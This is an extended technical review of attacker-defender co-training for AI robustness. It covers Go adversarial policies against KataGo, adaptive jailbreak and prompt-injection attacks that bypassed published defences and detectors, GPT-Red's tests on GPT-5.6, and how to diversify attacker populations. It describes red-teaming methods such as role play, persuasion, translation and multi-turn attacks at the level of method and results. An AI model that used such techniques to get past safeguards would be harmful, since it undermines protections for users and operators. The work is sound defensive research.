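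In small games, researchers can calculate the most that any attacker could win against a given defender and compare a trained attacker's result with it. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of the game, the attacker in *Approximate exploitability* reached 86% of that maximum against a player that moved at random and 93% against a trained player. In a much larger poker game, it reached 99% against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls.

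The attacker can also miss every weakness the defender has. In chess, it learned to beat a program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not the same program after 100,000 steps or more. The researchers believe it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. A success rate of zero can therefore mean either that the defender is strong or that the attacker never started learning.

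A strong all-round opponent can reveal much less of a defender's weakness than an attacker trained against that defender. In Leduc poker, a player very close to equilibrium won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from the same trained player. Equilibrium play protects a player from being exploited, but it isn't designed to take advantage of a particular opponent's mistakes.

### The Go programs

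The best-known demonstration is in the board game Go, where KataGo, a program trained by self-play, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained new attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. A new attacker would have lost almost every game, so they started it against early KataGo checkpoints and moved to stronger ones as it improved. They also gradually increased the number of positions KataGo examined before each move, called visits.

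Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without any such search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to end games too early. When the researchers added a rule to prevent this, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones that it could then capture. Human amateurs could beat this attacker, so it won by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by being better at Go.

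KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which this attack was under way. The old attacker then won 0 of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After more training against that version, the attacker won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now used 4,096 visits instead of 32. A test with only the old attacker would have missed the remaining weakness.

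Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove a weakness in KataGo with nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. With enough search, the final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers, but two further attackers beat it much more often.

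| Attacker | Computation, as a share of the final program's | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker, trained further from the eighth | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| New attacker, started from an early checkpoint | Under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| The same new attacker | Under 5% | 4,096 | 4% |

The final program still had its old defences, so cross-play against the earlier attackers would have made it look safe. Both successful attackers still used rings of stones, with differences that human players find subtle.

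Nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to beat only when it could search deeply. The new attacker rarely won against deeper search, but when KataGo used 256 visits, the attacker passed a 60% win rate after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the original KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a favourable case for defence, because the attacker has few legal moves and a defender doesn't have to trade safety against usefulness. Their results are therefore discouraging for language models, but the evidence is only indirect. Co-training a language model usually involves far more than nine changes of opponent, but each change is much smaller.

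### Designing the test

The new attacker should differ from the training partner in its starting weights and, ideally, its base model and seed requests. When Tseng and colleagues tested a KataGo version from December 2023, an attacker whose starting weights came from one already skilled at the ring attack found another ring attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. An attacker that started from an early checkpoint found an entirely different weakness and won 91% at 512 visits. Testing both kinds of attacker is therefore worthwhile.

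Restrictions on the training attacker also limit which attacks the defender meets. Paulus and colleagues penalise their attacker for drifting from its original model, which keeps its attacks close to ordinary language. They acknowledge that their work therefore covers only natural-language attacks. A test attacker trained without this penalty could also try kinds of text that the defender never saw in training.

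Researchers should train several attackers with different random seeds. If each run had a 30% chance of finding a certain weakness, one run would miss it 70% of the time, but five independent runs would all miss it only 17% of the time. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively badly against the programs they had trained on, which made those programs look robust. The ninth attacker then beat all of those programs, so the earlier attackers had probably just got stuck.

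The most successful attacker gives the tightest lower bound on how often attacks can succeed against the defender. But the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so researchers should choose the attacker on one set of requests and measure its success on another. They should also check its successes by hand, because an attacker that has learned to exploit the judge's errors would make the defender look weaker than it is.

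A single run can be enough to show that a defence fails. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that runs a new search for attacks against each new defence, reports results without repeated seeds because one success shows what an adaptive attacker can do. That reasoning doesn't justify using a single run to rank two defenders or to call one of them safe.

Any low success rate should be reported with the attacker's budget, such as training steps, queries to the defender or hours of computation. For example, OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks during the testing of GPT-5.6's safeguards used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU. A plot of success rate against budget is more informative because it also shows whether the attacker was still improving when the test ended.

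Even a flat training curve for the attacker can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker whose score against one defence stayed low until the middle of training. The attacker then found a few partly successful attacks and improved rapidly. Stopping the test earlier would have made the defence look strong.

A curve can also be flat because the attacker is limited. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 model on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, with three runs each, and plotted successes against the amount of text the attackers had produced. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

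The curve also shows how much computation it takes to break a defender, which exploitability does not measure. A chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. Tseng and colleagues therefore also count a program as more robust if training an attacker to beat it takes more computation.

To find out whether co-training helped, researchers need to train new attackers against both the original defender and the finished one, with the same budget for each. If the attackers succeed as often and as quickly against both, the rise in training reward brought little protection against a determined adversary.

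### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the new attacker makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. This would happen about 5% of the time if its true success rate were 1%. The usual 95% upper limit is the success rate at which the chance of seeing no successes falls to 5%, so here it is about 1% per attempt. After n failures and no successes, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

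If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an adversary who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To be confident that this chance is no more than 5%, a tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If attacks always succeed on one task in a hundred and never on the others, the average success rate is still 1%, but repeating an attack on the same task doesn't help. An adversary who can choose the task, however, only needs to find the weak one once. Attackers can also learn from their failures. With the same number of queries, Wallace and colleagues' attacker succeeded more often when it revised earlier drafts than when it made independent attempts, and the gap grew with more queries.

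The upper limit applies only to the attacker that was tested. The old Go attacker lost all 50 games, so the upper limit on its win rate was about 6%. After more training, it won 47% of its games. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the training had made it a different attacker.

### Static and adaptive tests of language models

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. For most of them, the previously reported attack success rates were near zero, but those tests used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated searches. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

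One comparison uses AgentDojo, a set of tasks for tool-using agents. The benchmark's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against two defences that change only the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Even the most resistant of four separate attack detectors let 71% of attacks through. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

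The adaptive attackers also had large computing budgets and detailed feedback, and some received the paper describing the defence. The gap therefore measures the combined effect of adaptation, effort and information. Many real adversaries would have less of all three, but a developer can't assume that every adversary will.

These results do not transfer directly to co-training. Three of the 12 defences trained a model on attacks, but none used an attacker that kept learning. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks as the model learned, and only against the types of attack it searched for. Co-training is closer to this approach than the three defences are.

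One of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, is also fairly close to attacker-defender training. Its designers trained a detector to withstand the strongest attacks their own procedure could find, and originally reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker got past it in every case. Training a defence against the strongest attacks its designers can find can therefore leave it open to a new attacker.

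### Self-RedTeam under adaptive attack

Liu and colleagues tested their defenders with three adaptive methods: X-Teaming, which is multi-turn, and PAIR and AutoDAN, which are single-prompt. The table gives attack success rates before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
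| Qwen, 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

All nine attack success rates fell, and PAIR's dropped by 39 to 50%. This is good evidence of skill beyond the training game, since none of the three methods was used in it. The evidence from X-Teaming is weaker, because each test had only 50 requests and only the smallest model improved clearly.

Two-thirds of the requests still succeed against Liu and colleagues' best model in a longer conversation, so their description of these results as strong adversarial robustness seems too generous. Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, so the defender had never been trained against multi-message attacks.

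All three methods search for attacks with ready-made models or algorithms instead of training an attacker against the defender. X-Teaming, for example, uses GPT-4o to plan attacks and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write them. The success rates are valid lower bounds on how often attacks can beat these defenders, but an attacker trained against them might do considerably better.

### GPT-Red against GPT-5.6

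Wallace and colleagues also let GPT-Red attack a series of OpenAI models in scenarios from a public contest on planted instructions. GPT-Red could test drafts on each model before submitting an attack. Its average success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives later OpenAI figures for indirect attacks on the model's three versions, with success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat.

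If attempts were independent, an adversary with a 3.77% success rate per attempt would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. With a 0.05% success rate, the chance would be 5% in 100 attempts. Instructions planted in tools and documents are the greater remaining danger.

GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks GPT-5.6 trained on, so it was not an independent attacker. GPT-5.6 had adapted to GPT-Red during training, but GPT-Red received no further training and could adapt only by revising its drafts. KataGo was in a similar position when the old attacker won 0 of 50 games against it.

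The result is still better evidence than a replay of stored attacks, since the scenarios were new and GPT-Red wrote fresh attacks for them. It also came from the model alone, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. GPT-5.6 clearly resists GPT-Red much better than its predecessors did. But the result doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against a new attacker trained against it, and the Go results are a reason to expect that such an attacker would succeed more often. OpenAI plans to train stronger successors to GPT-Red, and it could use them for this test if it measured them against GPT-5.6 before using their attacks to train another model.

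### Human contests

People are a more independent source of attacks because they don't share the training attacker's weights, reward or judge. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Collectively, the participants beat all 40 challenges, including a selected subset on which an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. This compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with a single algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search.

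Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the larger contest whose scenarios OpenAI later used for GPT-Red. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that no model resisted every attack. NIST, the US standards agency, considers such contests a unique way to assess security under attack.

A low success rate per attempt can still mean many successful attacks. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 3.4% of them, or 62,000, succeeded.

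Humans are no longer always the stronger attackers. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios recreated from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, compared with 13% for the human participants. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. A contest is therefore now valuable mainly because it is independent. GPT-5.6's perfect score on attacks stored from the earlier contest is weaker evidence than a live contest would be, because those attackers could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

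Contests are harder to interpret than automated tests because participants choose where to put their effort. A model can have few recorded failures because people gave up on it early or preferred an easier target. Prize rules also influence the attacks. Nasr and colleagues, for example, gave shorter attacks more points.

A contest could still test co-training directly. Organisers could enter the same model before and after training under anonymous labels, randomly assign participants to one of the two versions, and record every attempt. Gray Swan already kept the models in its contest anonymous. If people needed many more attempts to break the trained version, and it remained as useful on ordinary tasks, the improvement could not be due to a narrow training attacker.

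## Whether more varied opponents give wider defence

If training against a narrow attacker leaves a defender weak against other attacks, one possible remedy is to train it against more varied opponents. Researchers do this by keeping old opponents, training several attackers at once, rewarding attackers for novelty, or setting one attacker against many defenders. Most of these methods seem to make the attacks more varied. It is much less certain that the defender then resists more attacks it did not face in training, because few experiments change the variety of attacks without also changing their strength or the amount of training.

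### Old opponents and growing populations

The simplest way to vary opponents is a hall of fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed in 1990s research on co-evolution. It stores the best individual of every generation, and new individuals play a sample of these old champions as well as their current opponents. In attacker-defender training, developers would save attacker checkpoints at regular intervals and use them to generate some of the attacks on the defender. A defender that forgot an old defence would then lose reward. But the hall of fame contains only what the run has found, so it lacks any family of attacks that no attacker tried.

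Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds new opponents deliberately. Each side starts with one policy. The algorithm plays every attacker against every defender, records the average results in a table, and uses them to calculate an equilibrium mixture of each side's policies. It then trains a new attacker against the mixture of defenders and a new defender against the mixture of attackers, adds each to its side's population, and repeats.

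In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both sides start with only rock. The best response is paper, so each side adds it. With rock and paper available, both sides play paper at equilibrium. The best response to that is scissors, so each side adds it too. Once each side has all three moves, it can play the equilibrium mixture, which no further policy can beat. The process works only if training finds the best response every time. If training missed scissors, both sides would stop at paper, which always loses to scissors.

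DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, learned in a league with three kinds of player. The main agents played against themselves and against saved copies of all the league's players. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The designers periodically reset exploiters so that they would start their search again. Like the attackers that beat KataGo, an exploiter doesn't need to be a good all-round player.

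*Digital Red Queen* has since used parts of these methods with language models. Each new program must fight a growing history of earlier ones, and the programs converged towards a single general-purpose behaviour. That would suit a defender, but if attackers converged in the same way, the defender would train against less varied opponents.

To defend against planted instructions, a 2025 system called ARLAS trains a web agent against all earlier attacker checkpoints, and Zhang and colleagues' CoER also mixes in older attackers. *AgentSafeEvo* instead widens the initial training of a single attacker, which covers 13 subtypes of attack, 50 kinds of agent scenario and about 7,000 tools. During co-training, it also gives more weight to jobs on which the defender's results vary, since the defender learns nothing from a job it always fails.

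Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, store attacks instead of attackers. In their system, Safety Self-Play, one model plays both roles, and attacks that the defender handles badly go into a pool for replay. The priority of a stored attack is

(1 − r) + c √(ln N / (n + 1))

where r is the defender's latest reward on it (between 0 and 1), n is the number of times training has replayed it, N is the size of the pool and c is a constant. The first term favours attacks that still work, and the second favours attacks that training has rarely revisited. If N is 1,000 and c is 0.5, an attack with a reward of 0.6 that training has never replayed gets a priority of 1.71. It comes before one with a reward of 0 that training has replayed nine times, which gets 1.42.

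Once the defender handles a stored attack well enough, the attack is removed from the pool. This saves computation but gives up much of the hall of fame's protection, because replay no longer tests whether the defender can still stop that attack.

### Several attackers at once

Training can also update a whole population of attackers at the same time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) does this for control tasks in which an adversary disturbs an agent's actions. In each trial, the algorithm picks one adversary at random, and the agent and the adversaries learn from the results. The paper hypothesizes that an agent overfits less to a population than to a single adversary. It also predicts diminishing returns from larger populations, because each adversary gets fewer training steps. With a fixed training budget, each of ten attackers gets a tenth of the practice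 that a single attacker would, so a more varied pool may contain weaker attackers.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train four attackers and four defenders together. In the main task, an attacker edits real software, sometimes hiding a security flaw, and the defenders review the change. The researchers report that a single attacker-defender pair settles on one strategy and then stops learning, and that the defender's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving. They therefore measure progress against an outside attacker and older opponents.

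Every 50 rounds, a tournament replaces the weakest member of a population with a mutated copy of a stronger member or a blend of two survivors. Members count as stronger if they win more and if they differ from their nearest peer.

Pahwa and colleagues also applied the algorithm to jailbreaks, where the defender is a guard model that screens requests and answers. The attack success rate fell from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard, measured with a judge that had not set the training rewards. The defender did well against attacks from outside the training game, but variety may not be the reason. The population also changes how each model learns, because the algorithm calculates a model's advantage by comparing it with peers that faced the same task. In the code task, this comparison alone raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on flawed code and on clean code, by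 2.3 percentage points.

### Rewards for novelty

An attacker rewarded only for success repeats its most common successful attacks more and more often. Hong and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with curiosity-driven red-teaming, which also rewards the attacker for writing something new. *DiveR-CT* (2024) lists the terms in such a reward, including token entropy, distance in meaning from earlier attacks, difference in wording, and a penalty for gibberish, since nonsense can easily count as new.

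Novelty has to be worth enough to outweigh differences in success. Suppose one framing works 60% of the time and another 50%, and each attack earns a bonus of β(1 − s), where s is the share of recent attacks that use the same framing. The two framings earn the same total reward when the better one has a share of

p = 0.5 + 0.05/β

The better framing settles at 60% of attacks with β = 0.5, but at 100% with β = 0.1, where the bonus is too small to keep the other framing in use. Even a large bonus applies only to attacks that the attacker writes, so it is better at keeping a family of attacks in the pool than at bringing back a lost one.

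In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) have a language model write many different goals, each with its own test of success. They then train an attacker, rewarding it for reaching a given goal in ways that differ from its past attempts. Because the goal is fixed, the attacker can't earn the novelty reward by asking for something else. The method produced highly effective attacks that were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods, both for planted instructions and for jailbreaks. These experiments trained only attackers, so they can't show whether a defender would have benefited.

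Diversity terms do not always work as intended. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tests one and gives an example where it worked and another where it failed.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a novelty term with co-training. The attacker starts from 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them. Each successful attack incurs a penalty for resembling earlier successes in wording or meaning. The penalty rises faster than the similarity, from 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.83 at a similarity of 1, before weighting. The judge also learns during training, from answers labelled by several other models.

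The researchers removed the penalty, the co-training, or both to see what kept the attacks varied. Without co-training, only the attacker learned. The variety score combines differences in wording and meaning, and a higher score means more varied attacks. The last two columns give attack success rates against an easily broken model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and a more resistant one, Llama-3.1-8B.

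| Attacker's training | Variety score | Success, Nemotron | Success, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Co-training only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Co-training preserved much more variety in the attacks than the penalty did. Without either, the attacker repeated fixed templates that nearly always broke the weaker model but almost never broke the stronger one. A narrow attacker that does very well against one model can therefore be nearly useless against another.

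Tan and colleagues took these measurements in the fourth iteration of training, after about 800 attacker steps. In Tava's longer comparison, co-training preserved variety only for a time, so the advantage Tan and colleagues found might also have faded with further training.

### One attacker, many defenders

While developing GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, encouraged it to look for each defender's weakness. The final version of GPT-Red trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5.

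In the experiment with nine frozen defenders, some attacks failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned more than a single attack that works against every defender. This is weak evidence of variety, because an attacker with only two strategies could produce the same result. The paper gives no figures for how varied the attacks were with one defender or with nine. The experiment also compared only the attacks, not the defenders that training on them would produce.

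Adding defenders can also have the opposite effect, depending on how the attacker earns its reward. In GPT-Red's training, each attack has one target, and the attacker can test drafts on it first, whereas Tan and colleagues send the same attack to several models and add up the rewards.

Suppose a general attack succeeds 60% of the time against each of three defenders, while a specialised attack succeeds 90% of the time against one and 10% against the other two. An attacker that knows it faces the first defender does better with the specialised attack. But if the reward is averaged over all three defenders, the general attack is better, because the specialised one averages only 37%. GPT-Red's setup therefore encourages a different attack for each defender, while Tan and colleagues' setup encourages attacks that work on every model.

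Removing the extra models made Tan and colleagues' attacker less successful against all three test models. This is evidence that the extra models made the attacker stronger, but the comparison did not measure variety or the resulting defender.

### What the trained defenders could resist

*MAGIC* gives its attacker variety at the start and has no novelty reward. Before co-training, the attacker learns from 8,800 disguised requests that use 20 rewriting strategies, such as role play and persuasion. Each request comes with reasoning, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that explains the disguise. During co-training, the attacker also combined strategies, for instance by adding a persona and then translating the request into French.

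The defender improved a great deal on attacks from outside its training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's failure rate fell from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN. Qwen3Guard, which also set the training rewards, judged these responses. The improvement was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge and attack methods that were not used in training. The attacks' success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3% for PAIR and from 75.0% to 54.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies.

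*MAGIC*'s ablations vary whether the attacker learns and how strong it is. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak. The last column, d′, is calculated from the other two columns and measures how well the defender distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, separately from how readily it refuses.

| Defender's training | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
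| None | 70.1% | 0.8% | 1.88 |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 50.4% | 1.13 |
| Frozen attacker with the 20 strategies | 12.7% | 8.4% | 2.52 |
| Ordinary model as attacker, without the 20 strategies | 8.0% | 12.4% | 2.56 |
| Full system | 19.8% | 3.2% | 2.70 |

Judged by attack success alone, the full system was the worst of the trained versions, worse even than a defender trained without an attacker. But that defender refused half of the harmless requests. The three defenders trained with an attacker have similar values of d′, and the differences could easily be due to chance. On this benchmark, training on disguised requests at all seems to have mattered more than which attacker wrote them.

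The attacker without the 20 strategies is the closest example here of a less varied opponent, but removing the strategies also made it weaker. The ablation can't show whether the reduced variety or the reduced strength affected the defender.

Tan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter defender also improved on outside benchmarks. After ten iterations, attack success fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, which is based on government rules and company policies. Their ablations measured only the attacker, so they don't show how the defender would have done without the novelty penalty or the extra models.

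Wang and colleagues tested how replay affects the defender. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six attack methods in their ablation.

| Model | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 6.5% | 5.3% |

Replay helped all four models, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the training. Before any training, the same attacks succeeded against Qwen 78% of the time on average. Replay also gives the model extra practice on its failures, so the benefit could come from harder or additional examples rather than more varied ones.

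More frequent refusals are another possible explanation. Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals, so a defender that refused everything would earn the full reward. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. The competing defences led to more refusals, but the comparison doesn't include the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues also argue that co-evolution alone is enough to keep attacks varied. Their attacker scored about as well on variety as Jailbreak-R1, a system that explicitly rewards variety. However, the score measures only variety in wording, not in strategy. The two systems also differ in more than this reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of co-evolution.

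### Strength and training schedule

A more varied attacker is often also stronger or weaker, and that difference in strength can greatly affect the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues used attackers of two sizes. In separate tests on GPT-4.1, the 7-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 69.5% of HarmBench requests with a single message, compared with 79.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The defender that trained with the larger attacker failed less often on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak. If the larger attacker had also had a novelty reward, someone comparing the two might have credited that reward with the improvement.

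The evidence for an effect of attacker strength is modest, because greater caution explains part of the difference on WildJailbreak and each defender comes from one run. If both set-ups have a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between runs, as the researchers' repeated co-training did on WildJailbreak, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2 = 7.6 points. The observed difference was 10.5 points. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare how varied the two attackers were. The larger one may have known more strategies, although the nearly equal results on DAN give little sign of this.

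The order of training matters too. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, ran three rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns generating data and learning from it. They then trained another copy of the original defender on all three rounds of data in a single update. On their own test set, 7.0% of attacks succeeded against the defender trained in rounds and 26.8% against the one trained in a single update. Both defenders had the same training data, so the variety of the attacks can't explain the gap.

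Diao and colleagues' defender still had clear weaknesses after facing a series of attackers. The newest attacker succeeded against it 74.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the original attacker.

### Variety and coverage

A varied pool of opponents can still miss important attacks. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) distinguishes an attacker's coverage from its diversity. Coverage is the ability to find failures under many safety policies and, optionally, in many languages. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful attacks for one policy and language. An attacker that found hundreds of topics under one policy and nothing under the others would be diverse but have poor coverage.

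The range of techniques a defender faces matters as well as the range of topics. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, attackers in the population concentrated on different topics. We can't tell from topic counts whether a defender has met many kinds of deception, because the same disguise can work for fraud and for hacking. The paper also describes distinct strategies, based on specific examples.

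Suppose one pool divides its attacks equally among eight fictional settings, and another divides them equally between fiction and false claims of authority. If each setting counts as a separate strategy, the effective number of strategies is eight in the first pool and two in the second. But if learning to see through one story helps with all of them, the defender learns only one defence from the first pool, while training against the second also prepares it for false claims of authority. An entropy bonus can produce variety like the first pool's, as it did when Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker added documentaries and screenplays to its crime novels.

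*MAGIC*'s results on DAN may reflect good coverage, since DAN relies on role play, which was one of the attacker's 20 starting strategies. Failures on DAN fell by 87 to 98% for the three models tested, compared with 39% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' co-training. If coverage explains the drop, removing only the role-play examples from the attacker's initial training should make failures rise again. Testing this would take few resources, but the test should use a judge other than Qwen3Guard.

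### An experiment that would isolate variety

The cleanest first test would use stored attacks, because live attackers change in strength as they learn. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect attacks from many attackers, sort them into families by technique, and measure how often each attack succeeds against a frozen copy of the untrained defender.
2. Build pools of the same size, with the same harmful requests, similar lengths and the same average success rate. Some pools contain one family each, and others contain eight families in equal shares.
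3. Train copies of the defender on each pool with the same number of updates, the same schedule and the same judge. Each pool also needs harmless requests written in the style of its attacks, so that refusing the style doesn't pay.
4. Test every defender on families missing from all the pools, and on harmless requests. Then train new attackers against each defender with equal budgets.

The comparison should include several single-family opponent pools, each with a different family. With only one, a wide pool might do better only because that family was poor for training the defender.

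The benefit of a wide pool comes from coverage if defenders do better only on the eight families they trained against, but if they also do better on the missing families, they have learned something more general. A different judge should score the final tests, since varied training may also favour a defender that learns what scores well with the training judge.

The experiment needs more runs than most of these studies had. If results on the held-out test also vary between runs by 5.4 points, researchers would need about 20 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about six of each kind. Stored attacks make this many runs practical because no attacker has to learn during them.

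A second experiment could use live attackers, one with a novelty reward and one without. Matching their strength would be harder, because rewarding novelty usually lowers an attacker's success rate. Tan and colleagues' attacker succeeded against Nemotron 85.4% of the time with the penalty and 90.9% without it. Researchers could regularly test both attackers against the same frozen defender and, whenever one did better, replace it with an earlier checkpoint. They should also report how often each attacker beats the defender it trains with, because two attackers that do equally well against the frozen defender may not be equally hard for the defenders learning from them.
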